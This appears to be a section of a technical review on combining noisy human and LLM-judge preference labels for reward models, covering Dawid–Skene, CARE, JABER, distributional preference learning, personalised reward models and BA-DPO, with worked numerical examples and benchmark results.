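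Raters do not all need to judge every item. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, proved that an analyst can recover the confusion matrices from pairs of raters who share some items, provided that some raters are good at recognising each class. They suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters has a certain number in common. They also call conditional independence "debatable", but consider the model very useful in practice.

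Estimating c precisely can require many shared comparisons. If two raters with 80% accuracy and independent errors share 20 comparisons, their c of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.21. Reducing this to 0.05 takes about 350 shared comparisons. MultiPref's four labels per comparison give six pairs of raters, but its 227 raters form more than 25,000 possible pairs.

Pooling helps because the algorithm compares each rater with everyone who judged the same items, not just one partner. The number of labels per person still limits how precisely each rater's accuracy can be estimated. The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons, so even with a complete answer key, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

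Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version for such data, which shrinks each rater's confusion matrix towards the average, much as PEBS does with offsets and slopes. It generally predicted better than the original model in earlier simulations and examples. But if most raters share a bias, the average matrix has it too, and shrinkage doesn't remove it.

### Learning rewards from a crowd

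Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested a close relative of Dawid–Skene in reward learning in *Crowd-PrefRL*. They taught simulated robots to move by having a crowd compare pairs of short clips of the robots' behaviour. They used the Spectral Meta-Learner, which also assumes independent errors, to combine the crowd's choices. This method arranges the agreement between all pairs of raters in a matrix. Its off-diagonal entries are the products a_i · a_j from the earlier formula, so its leading eigenvector estimates the raters' relative accuracies, which serve as voting weights. The method needs no repeated rounds and takes only a few lines of code.

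Chhan and colleagues drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 simulated raters, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points, and it did best in crowds whose members differed most in accuracy. It also beat the best individual rater in nearly all cases.

Chhan and colleagues then trained policies with two crowds of 15. For the crowd where weighting reduced the labelling error by about 4 points, policies trained on the weighted labels earned higher true rewards than those trained on majority votes in all three environments. For the crowd where the two methods were about equally accurate, the benefit was small. The team dropped the two best and two worst of ten training runs before calculating each average, so the results are less certain than ten runs would suggest.

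Another experiment simulated a crowd of 15 raters, of whom 11 wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. When the robot had trained only briefly, the voting weights clearly separated the two groups. After longer training, the robot did both things well, so the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them. PRISM's similar response pairs likewise hid differences in taste.

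These results show that weighting can improve a reward when raters differ in accuracy. The experiments don't test errors shared by the majority, because Chhan and colleagues assume that most raters judge by the true reward. If most raters liked jumping for a bad reason, the method would treat jumping as the goal and everyone else as the minority. The experiments also required every rater to label every comparison, which is unrealistic for human feedback, and the team had not yet tried the method with people.

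### Careless and adversarial raters

Dawid–Skene is most useful when some raters are inaccurate and their errors are independent. The table shows three hypothetical panels, each with enough data for the method to estimate the raters' accuracies well. In each panel, three raters are right 80% of the time and make independent errors.

| Other raters on the panel | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
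| Four who click at random | 77% right | 90% right |
| Two who are wrong 80% of the time, independently | 65% right | 94% right |
| Two who copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time | 90% right | 80% right |

The method gives no weight to raters who click at random and reverses the votes of raters who are usually wrong, so a rater who misread the instructions and keeps marking the worse response still supplies useful evidence. The full version also discounts raters who always give the same answer, because their labels don't depend on the true class. A developer with several labels per comparison and raters of varying accuracy has good reason to prefer the method to a majority vote, as long as the raters work separately.

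Raters who coordinate are harder to handle. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, allowed adversaries to depart from the model in any way and to cooperate, but assumed that honest raters make independent errors. Under that assumption, the honest raters' agreement rates have a simple mathematical structure that the adversaries' rates need not share. The method uses this structure to sort raters into two groups, and it needs at least five honest raters when there are two possible labels.

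Sorting the raters into groups doesn't show which group is honest. To identify the honest group, Traganitis and Giannakis need either one trusted rater or the assumption that most raters are honest. If most raters reward length, that assumption fails, as does screening by agreement. The developer would need a trusted rater or some comparisons with verified answers to find out.

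## Models that add a shared factor to rater errors

Dawid–Skene has only one hidden variable, the true class, so it treats all agreement between raters as a sign of accuracy. Several newer models add a second hidden variable that can also make raters agree, such as the difficulty of a comparison or a taste that some raters share.

### Random effects in medical testing

Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996) proposed a model of this kind for diagnostic tests in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*. Applied to comparisons, it gives each comparison i a hidden value s_i from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

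log-odds that rater j picks the better response = α_j + β_j · s_i

Here α_j sets the rater's accuracy on a typical comparison, and β_j measures how strongly s_i affects that rater. With α = 1.39 and β = 1, a rater is right 80% of the time when s_i is 0, 92% when it is 1 and 60% when it is −1. Two such raters make most of their mistakes on the same comparisons, those with a low s_i. If β is 0 for everyone, the model reduces to Dawid–Skene. The full model needs at least four yes-or-no tests, one more than Dawid–Skene.

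In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took five tests. Four were blood tests whose results could be correlated, and the fifth was an independent laboratory culture. They generated 1,000 datasets per scenario and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

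When the blood tests were correlated among infected patients and the model ignored this, the intervals for the blood tests' sensitivity contained the true value about 80% of the time. The intervals for the culture's specificity did so less than 15% of the time, the worst result, even though the culture was the one test independent of the others. Models that allowed for the correlation had good coverage. Allowing for it when it was absent increased the uncertainty by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers doubt it exists. Their most general model, which also allowed correlation among healthy patients, had convergence problems in 3–13% of datasets.

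These results are probably optimistic for human feedback. The fitted models specified which four tests might be correlated and assumed that s_i affected all four equally, whereas developers seldom know which raters share a trait.

The team also reanalysed tests of 320 Thai hospital patients for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Estimates of a blood test's specificity differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which correlations the model allowed. Models that allowed only one pair of tests to be correlated predicted too few patients with five positive or five negative results. Developers could run the same check on raters. More unanimous votes than the model predicts would suggest that something besides the true answer is making raters agree, though it wouldn't show whether they are right.

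### Subtypes and hidden sources

In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard name finite mixtures as the other main extension of latent class models. These mixtures sort items into a few hidden types instead of placing them on a continuous scale. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) developed a related model for crowd workers in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*. It divides each true class into several subtypes (*Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information*, 2020), and workers' reliability can differ between them. The model handles missing labels and large crowds, and it had the highest average accuracy of ten methods on 17 real datasets.

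The earlier voting example has this structure: raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 40% of the time when a shared trait misleads them. With enough labels, fitting the model could separate the comparisons into four kinds, on which 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of raters pick response a. But the same four kinds would appear if the comparisons where the trait misleads raters were instead just difficult, with raters right 60% of the time. The labels therefore can't be used to determine which response is better in the 60% and 40% kinds.

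Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, looked for groups of raters instead. In their model, each group follows its own hidden source, which is sometimes wrong, and each rater reproduces the source's answer with some random error. The sources are independent once the true answer is known. This model is a good description of several raters copying the same AI assistant.

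To find the groups, the method takes the covariance r between every two raters' labels. For comparisons in random order, this is the quantity c from the Dawid–Skene section. It then gives each pair i, j a dependence score:

score for i and j = Σ |r_ij · r_kl − r_il · r_kj|, summed over pairs of other raters k and l

If all the raters are independent, each r is a product of two accuracies and every term is zero. In the earlier four-rater example, raters 1 and 2 share a trait and have a covariance of 0.56, while every other pair has 0.36. The score is 0.144 for raters 1 and 2 and also for raters 3 and 4, who do not share a trait. Adding a fifth, independent rater raises the score for raters 1 and 2 to 0.432 and leaves every other pair at 0.144. Four raters are therefore too few to identify the dependent pair, which helps explain why the diagnostic checks described earlier so often flagged the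 wrong tests.

Even with five raters, the labels do not determine why the raters' errors are dependent. The labels would look the same if raters 1 and 2 were independent and right 87% of the time, while the other three shared a source and were each right 74% of the time. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not identified in general. With three or more groups, their method can estimate each source's accuracy, but only by assuming that the sources' errors are independent.

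The team tested the method on data from a contest to detect cancer mutations, in which about a hundred programs labelled over 100,000 items. On three datasets its error rates were 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumed independence. A weighted vote that assumed independence did no better with the programs' true accuracies than with estimated ones, so the remaining loss came from ignoring the dependence.

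### How CARE separates quality from confounders

*CARE* (Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable Evaluation), by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to panels of LLM judges. It assumes that scores depend on a response's true quality Q and on one or more confounders C, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. Neither Q nor C appears in the data.

CARE first calculates the covariances between the judges' scores and inverts that matrix to get the precision matrix, Θ. Each entry of Θ shows whether two judges' scores are still related once the scores of all the others are known. If Q and C were visible, most pairs of judges would have no remaining connection. Because they are hidden, their influence spreads across the matrix, but in a simple pattern with only as many dimensions as there are hidden factors. CARE therefore splits the matrix in two:

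Θ = S − L

The sparse part S, which is mostly zeros, contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. The low-rank part L contains the influence of the hidden factors. CARE chooses S and L to minimise

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖*)

The first term measures misfit, ‖S‖₁ penalizes direct links, and ‖L‖* penalizes extra factors. The constants γ and τ set the size of these penalties.

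One version of the method, CARE-SVD, takes the eigenvectors of L as the factors. Each eigenvector is a list of loadings, which show how strongly each judge responds to that factor. L alone doesn't determine the factors, because an analyst could mix quality and length into two new factors without changing L. CARE-SVD rules this out by assuming that the factors are independent, differ in strength and have orthogonal loadings, meaning that if you multiply each judge's loadings on two factors and add up the products across judges, you get zero. Orthogonality holds if each judge responds to only one factor, but fails if every judge likes both quality and length, because all the products are then positive. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality do little harm, but a taste shared by every judge is a large departure.

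The other version, CARE-Tensor, doesn't need orthogonal loadings. In the simplest case Q and C each have two values, which makes four possible states. CARE-Tensor uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, then averages the products of one score from each group:

E[X₁ ⊗ X₂ ⊗ X₃] = Σ π_qc · μ₁ ⊗ μ₂ ⊗ μ₃

The sum runs over the four states, π_qc is the share of responses in each, and μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the three groups' average scores in that state. The factors of a two-group table of products can be rotated, as L can, but a three-way table normally has only one such decomposition. The groups must be independent within each state. In a simulation with 12 judges, choosing the groups from the estimated links instead of at random reduced the error more than tenfold.

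### Results on 12 benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 fairly small LLM judges of up to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, where the error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. CARE-SVD improved by only 9% on plain averaging, a more natural choice for scores, which had an error of 0.686. UltraFeedback's reference scores also come partly from GPT-4, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the judges.

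Five of the other six benchmarks are preference datasets, and the sixth covers toxic comments. The table gives the share of comparisons on which each method matched the recorded preference.

| Preference dataset | Majority vote | Average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
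| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor is more convincing than CARE-SVD. It beat all seven competing methods on five of the six benchmarks, while CARE-SVD did worse than plain averaging on three of the preference datasets. Zhao and colleagues chose the penalties using a validation set with known answers, which made up 15% of the data, so the results needed some outside labels.

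The table measures success by agreement with human preferences. If people and LLM judges both favor lists, for example, a method that rewards lists will score well. The results are good evidence that CARE removes some biases specific to LLM judges, but they can't show that it removes a bias the judges share with people.

In another test, the team used responses to which other researchers had added emojis or a fake citation and measured how much the combined score changed. Emojis and similar decoration moved CARE-SVD's score by 0.375 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.506 for the plain average. Fake citations moved it by 0.233 points, compared with 0.325. CARE-SVD reduced these biases by about a quarter.

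### When the strongest factor is a taste

After finding the factors, CARE has to identify which one is quality. CARE-SVD treats the strongest as quality, on the assumption that quality affects all judges while confounders are weaker or affect only a few. CARE-Tensor uses the same factor to identify which of its four states contain the good responses.

Some evidence supports treating the strongest factor as quality. When Zhao and colleagues tried each factor on the numerical benchmarks, the strongest always gave the lowest error, although two of the six benchmarks had only one usable factor. They also fitted CARE-SVD to a panel of ten LLM judges, two human raters and two simple programs that responded to length or keywords. The length program had a loading of 0.10 on the strongest factor and 0.74 on the second, while both humans had loadings of about 0.34 on the first and less than 0.08 on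 the second. CARE-SVD can evidently isolate a bias that only a few judges have. However, four of the LLM judges had loadings on the supposed quality factor about twice as high as the humans'. The humans may have been noisier, or the factor may partly reflect what those models have in common.

The rule can fail when every rater has the bias. Suppose six raters score every response. Raters 1 to 3 add one point for each unit of quality and one for each unit of length. Raters 4 to 6 can't recognise quality and respond only to length. Quality and length are unrelated and have equal variance, and each rater's scores include independent noise of equal variance.

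Even with unlimited data and a perfect split into S and L, the strongest factor gives a weight of 1.62 to each of the first three raters and 1 to each of the others. The combined score is then proportional to

1.62 × (quality + length) + 1 × length = 1.62 × quality + 2.62 × length

The second factor gives weights of 1 and −1.62, which produce quality − 0.62 × length. The table gives each combination in terms of quality and length, leaving out the noise.

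| Combined score | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Strongest factor (CARE-SVD's choice) | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Second factor | 0.85 | −0.53 |

CARE-SVD improves slightly on the plain average but still mostly measures length. If one response is one unit better and one unit shorter than another, CARE-SVD scores the worse response higher, whereas the second factor would have ranked them correctly.

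Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for cases where the rule may be wrong. One is to prefer a factor whose loadings are similar in size across competent judges. In this example, that test would also favour the length factor, because all six raters have positive loadings on it, while the second factor has positive loadings for some raters and negative ones for others. The other is to compare the factors with a small set of human ratings. When the raters are human, those ratings would have to be free of the raters' shared taste.

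In a similar simulation in the paper, most scores depend only on a confounder. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but Zhao and colleagues gave it the correct grouping of judges and used some examples with known answers to identify which states were good.

### From LLM judges to human raters

All of CARE's benchmark results come from LLM judges that score every item. CARE needs the covariance between every pair of judges to calculate the precision matrix. Collecting many scores from a dozen LLMs is cheap, but human raters usually each see a small, different part of the data.

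Community Alignment's 3,603 raters form about 6.5 million possible pairs. If ten people judged each of the 2,582 prompts with overlapping ratings, at most about 116,000 pairs, or fewer than 2%, would share a prompt. Most of the rater-by-rater matrix would be empty, and most of the remaining entries would rest on a single prompt, so CARE can't be run on such data as is. The subtype model of Li and colleagues can handle missing labels, but it still has to estimate how each rater behaves on each subtype, and most raters supply few labels.

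A developer could instead ask a small panel to label the same set of comparisons. Twelve people judging 500 comparisons each would provide 6,000 labels and estimate c for each pair of raters to within about 0.04. That is affordable and would probably reveal groups within the panel, but it wouldn't describe raters outside the panel or make a taste that all twelve share easier to recognise. Treating each contractor's average as one judge would also fill the matrix, but would hide differences within each workforce.

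Comparisons create a further difficulty for CARE-Tensor. With the two randomisations that Dawid–Skene also requires, every pattern of picks is as common as its reverse. The product of three picks, coded +1 and −1, then averages zero, so the three-way table adds no information beyond the pairwise agreement rates. Zhao and colleagues note that the same happens with normally distributed scores. LLM judges often favour one position, so the preference benchmarks may have kept some asymmetry.

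### JABER: keeping both explanations open

CARE chooses one factor and treats it as quality. *JABER* (Joint Alias-Preserving Belief for Evidence Routing; Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) is for a developer who already has a label and is deciding whether to pay for more judgements. It keeps a probability for each combination of whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is active, and updates all of these probabilities after each new judgement.

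Suppose a label favours the longer response. The developer gives it a 60% chance of being correct and puts the chance of a shared length bias at 30%, independently of whether the label is correct. The probability that another judge supports the label is

σ(±w + d)

with +w if the label is correct and −w if it is wrong. The shift d applies only if the bias is active. With w = 1 and d = 2, judges support a correct label 73% of the time when there is no bias, and they also support a wrong label 73% of the time when the bias is active.

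If 15 of 20 further judges support the label, a method that treats them as independent estimates a probability of more than 99.99% that the label is correct. JABER's estimate is 78%, because the judgements can't distinguish a correct label without bias from a wrong label with bias, although they almost rule out the other two combinations. More judgements of the same kind would leave the estimate near 78%. As a target for a reward model, 78% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.3, and the overconfident estimate to a gap of more than 10.

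A judgement from an equally accurate source without the length bias is much more useful. A single one raises the estimate to 91% if it supports the label and lowers it to 56% if it doesn't. JABER plans several steps ahead and compares the costs of accepting the label, asking another judge to check it, getting a new label, sending the case to an arbitrator or leaving it unresolved. This choice depends on the full set of probabilities. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that two cases with the same overall chances of a correct label and of bias can require different next steps.

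Existing data suggest that agreement is sometimes uninformative. On a deliberately difficult part of LLMBar, a dataset of comparisons with human reference answers, later judgements supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Buying more of those judgements cost more than accepting the first choice.

The evidence that JABER itself improves decisions is limited. In simulations with one bias and high penalties for errors, it reduced the total cost of judgements and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The main live test used 40 factual claims, and all the judges were LLMs. JABER made no errors, but neither did four of the seven alternatives, while treating judgements as independent led to one error. JABER's cost was 2.67% lower than that of the version that tracked correctness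 and bias separately.

JABER needs only a few judgements per comparison, so in that respect it suits human data better than CARE. But it doesn't learn the strengths of judges and biases as it runs, and its guarantees assume that the developer knows them. In the live test, the team estimated them from 16 other claims with known answers. Bad estimates can raise costs. In one test on health questions, JABER used an estimate that new labels would be right 72.7% of the time and left every question unresolved. The new labels were actually right 80% of the time, and when they were cheap, accepting them would have cost less than leaving the questions unresolved.

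## Rater traits inside the reward model

Dawid–Skene and CARE clean up or combine judgements before reward training starts. A developer can instead model the raters within the reward model. These methods differ mainly in how much they let the reward vary between raters: not at all, by rater type, along several dimensions, or only in the weight on one attribute.

### One reward for everyone

A standard reward model scores a response the same way for every rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's traits, the day of the week and the instructions the rater followed. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards follow the Borda ranking described earlier, which orders responses by their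 average win rate.

Suppose raters compare three answers to a factual question. Answer a is short and correct, b is long, confident and wrong, and c is long and vague. The raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 45% (like long answers) | b | c | a |
| 15% | a | c | b |

The correct answer, a, beats both b and c by 55% to 45%, so its Borda score is 0.55. The wrong answer, b, loses to a but beats c by 85% to 15%, so its score is (0.45 + 0.85)/2 = 0.65. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards are 0.71 for a, 0.99 for b and 0 for c. The reward model therefore ranks b first, although most raters prefer a to b.

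This result depends on including c in the comparisons. If the developer had collected comparisons only between a and b, the correct answer would have scored 0.20 higher than the wrong one. If the first group falsely claimed to prefer c to b, the wrong answer's score would drop to 0.45 and the correct answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

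Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. In an example from the same paper, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the value of a response by 1 point for 80% of customers and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average effect is +1.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour leaving the information out, so the reward is 1.39 lower when it is included. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the Borda ranking too.

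Hidden context can be harmless if it adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response, because the learned ranking then generally matches the ranking by average value. Rater traits are different because they affect only responses with a particular attribute.

### Using the spread of rewards as a warning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

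P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters prefer a 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, the figure is 64%. A wide distribution marks a response that raters judge inconsistently, and a developer can then read the response and look for the reason.

For a whole dataset, the method calculates r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses' mean rewards. The team tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The version that uses a normal distribution gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. A second version, which gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, showed the same drop but had lower values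 throughout (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). An r² of 0.5 is therefore not a warning in itself, and values are comparable only within the same version.

The spread can also be used to score responses more cautiously. The team scored responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of them. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 20.3% with the version that uses a normal distribution and 13.4% with the other version. Accuracy on the helpfulness labels was about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

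This worked because the two sets of labels conflicted. If every rater is impressed by confidence, a confident wrong answer gets a high mean and a narrow spread, just as an excellent answer would. The warning signal detects disagreement, so, like agreement coefficients, it misses errors that all the raters share.

### A few types of rater

A mixture model assumes that raters belong to a small number of types, each with its own reward. Dawid–Skene sorts comparisons into hidden classes, whereas a mixture sorts the raters:

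P(one rater's labels) = Σ_t q_t · Π_i σ(r_t(chosen_i) − r_t(rejected_i))

Here q_t is the share of raters in type t, r_t is that type's reward, and the product runs over the rater's comparisons.

EM-DPO fits such a mixture without a separate reward model. It starts with a probability that each rater belongs to each type, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Train one policy per type with DPO, giving each label a weight equal to the probability that its rater belongs to that type.
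2. Update each rater's probabilities according to how well each policy predicts that rater's labels.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and the first type's policy gives each of a rater's picks a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.5 under the second. One label raises the probability that the rater is of the first type from 50% to 58%, and ten raise it to 97%. The method therefore needs rater identities and several labels per person. Even then, two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate the types, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

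A developer who wants to release one system still has to combine the policies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a companion method, MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret of any type. Regret is what a type loses by not having its own best policy. If type A loses 3 points under B's policy and type B loses 1 point under A's, the solution is to use A's policy for 75% of answers, which gives both types a regret of 0.75. Because the calculation doesn't depend on the size of each type, it protects minorities with unusual tastes, but it would also protect a small group with a shared misconception.

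If all the raters have the misconception, every type's policy learns it, and no mixture of those policies can remove it.

### A personal vector for each rater

Sorting raters into types is crude, because two raters may agree about formality and disagree about length. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward shared by both users scores the two responses about equally, which suits neither. Personalised reward models instead give each rater a vector, a short list of numbers that changes how the model scores responses. Between types and individual vectors, *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users' preferences into clusters, which helps with new users who have given little feedback.

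Variational preference learning (VPL) uses an encoder to turn a rater's past comparisons into a probability distribution for that rater's vector z. A reward model then calculates the reward r(x, y, z) from the prompt x, the response y and the vector z. Training favours accurate predictions and, to prevent overfitting, penalises distributions of z that differ from a standard normal distribution.

If the reward model ignores z, the encoder can produce the same distribution for everyone and incur no penalty, which leaves a single shared reward. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this collapse in practice. They diagnosed it by reversing all of a rater's picks to create an imaginary rater with opposite tastes. The average vector for the imaginary rater was roughly the original with its signs reversed in a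 working model, but the same as the original in a collapsed one.

Their method trains the encoder to produce these mirror images. They tested it on simulated raters who each followed one of four criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness, using scores from GPT-4. VPL collapsed at every penalty strength they tried. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL predicted 57.1% of preferences correctly, compared with 57.4% for a single reward, 57.7% for distributional preference learning and 62.2% for the new method. With only two criteria, VPL's vectors varied between raters but barely improved its predictions. A developer should therefore check both that personal vectors vary between raters and that they improve accuracy on new comparisons.

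Low-rank reward models are simpler. In LoRe, a method from 2025, all raters share a few basic scoring functions s_1, s_2 and so on, and rater k has a weight for each:

r_k(x, y) = w_k1 · s_1(x, y) + w_k2 · s_2(x, y) + …

With eight functions, the analyst has to estimate only eight numbers per rater. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. It also allows negative weights, so one rater can penalise what another rewards. The analyst can then easily test whether personal differences matter by setting all the deviations to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls.

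The Community Alignment test used 200 raters with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model was about 67% accurate on new comparisons, 3 percentage points better than the existing reward model it started from. Removing individual raters' deviations from the population-average weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and restricting the test to raters with at least 200 or 250 comparisons made no difference. For raters who were not in the training data, personal weights fitted to five comparisons reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and weights fitted to 50 were no better than the population average. Personal weights also didn't help on PRISM, which has much less data per rater.

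LoRe did worse than the model it started from. Its published accuracy was higher because of a bug in the released code, which stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list. A model could therefore identify the rejected response by its brackets and quotation marks. Fixing the format reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

A null result like this could mean that the method can't find personal tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated raters with conflicting tastes. A single reward was right 52% of the time, compared with 91% for personal rewards. They also planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, and the method found them. So the method would probably have found strong, simple differences, but it could have missed weaker ones. All the tests also used one underlying reward model, which may not represent some of the differences between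 responses that matter to people.

The result can hold even though Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment vary widely in their preference for lists. Accuracy improves only when a rater's own taste reverses the predicted winner, and Movva and colleagues estimate that only about 18% of raters prefer prose, some of them slightly.

The population average matters most for shared errors, and the method does not separate quality from a taste that everyone has. In Community Alignment, the average was weakly aligned with confidence and formatting, among other attributes. The size of the alignment depended on which language model had written the examples that defined each attribute, so it is hard to say more. Length was evidently not a major influence in that dataset, since always picking the response with more words would have matched only 50.8% of the labels.

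### One coefficient for a declared attribute

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, gives raters much less freedom. All raters share one reward and differ only in how strongly they favour an attribute that the developer has named in advance. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use the model

P(rater k prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + θ_k(δ_a − δ_b))

where δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and θ_k is rater k's bias towards it. The last term matches the interaction term for attributes in the section on Rasch models. The difference is that BA-DPO estimates it while the policy trains and then discards it, so the released policy doesn't include it.

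In DPO, the policy's implicit reward takes the place of r. Let u be the amount by which that reward favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and let b_k = θ_k(δ_chosen − δ_rejected). The loss for each label is −log σ(u + b_k), and the label pushes the policy towards the chosen response with a strength proportional to

σ(−u − b_k)

Ordinary DPO uses σ(−u). Suppose the policy has no preference between two responses, so u = 0, and the rater's bias is θ_k = 1. Under DPO, every label would have a weight of 0.50. Under BA-DPO, the weight depends on what the rater picked:

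- 0.27 if the rater picked the response with the attribute over one without it, because bias may explain the pick.
- 0.73 if the rater picked the response without the attribute, against the bias.
- 0.50 if both responses have the attribute or neither does.

If the two responses are equally good, this rater picks the one with the attribute 73% of the time. Over 100 such labels, the total push towards the attribute (73 × 0.27) equals the total push away from it (27 × 0.73). DPO would weight all 100 labels the same, so the net push would be towards the attribute.

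There are three ways to set up the coefficients. The pooled variant uses one θ for everybody, so it works on datasets that don't record who gave each label. A second variant gives each rater a free θ_k. The shared-mean variant writes

θ_k = θ̄ + ε_k

where θ̄ is the average bias and ε_k is rater k's deviation from it.

The last two variants can describe the same biases, but they learn at different speeds. Each free θ_k changes only in response to its own rater's labels, while every comparison that involves the attribute updates θ̄. With m raters who contribute equally, the average moves m times faster in the shared-mean variant under plain gradient descent. The difference is smaller with the Adam optimiser, which the team used, but it still matters. In one set of runs with 227 raters, the free coefficients removed 17% of the length that DPO had added to answers, and the shared-mean variant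 removed 54%. Assigning the labels to raters at random hardly changed the result for the free coefficients (16%), so a lack of information about who gave which label doesn't explain their smaller effect.

The average across raters matters most because a policy has no information about which rater it is answering. If it learns to favour an attribute, it favours that attribute for every rater.

### Tests with simulated raters

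Ferrara and colleagues first planted biases of known size. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and added signatures with first names that American studies of discrimination associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters, in three classes of 20, supplied four labels per pair. On average, the raters favoured woman-coded names and Black-coded names by about 1 in log-odds each. All three classes favoured woman-coded names, but one class leaned against Black-coded ones.

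The table shows how likely a small language model (half a billion parameters) was to sign with each kind of name after training, and how much of DPO's shift each method removed.

| Method | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.50 | 0.52 | |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.55 | 0.61 | 89% and 81% |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 0.54 | 0.60 | 91% and 83% |
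| Group-DRO | 0.93 | 0.94 | 8% and 11% |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 9% and 61% |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, BA-DPO removed 93–95% of the shift. An LLM judge rated its answers, with signatures removed, about as highly as DPO's.

The baselines show why a method for disagreement is the wrong tool for a shared bias. Group-DRO gives more weight to whichever group of raters the policy currently fits worst. When every group favours woman-coded names, changing the weights of the groups changes little, and across both models the method removed only 4–18% of the shift. EM-DPO was looking for three types but put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one. It did reduce the bias towards Black-coded names, but by mixing policies with opposite biases, which is possible only when some raters lean the other way. Both methods accommodate differences between raters and leave in place a bias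 that all of them hold. (The team wrote its own versions of both, so the original code might perform somewhat differently.)

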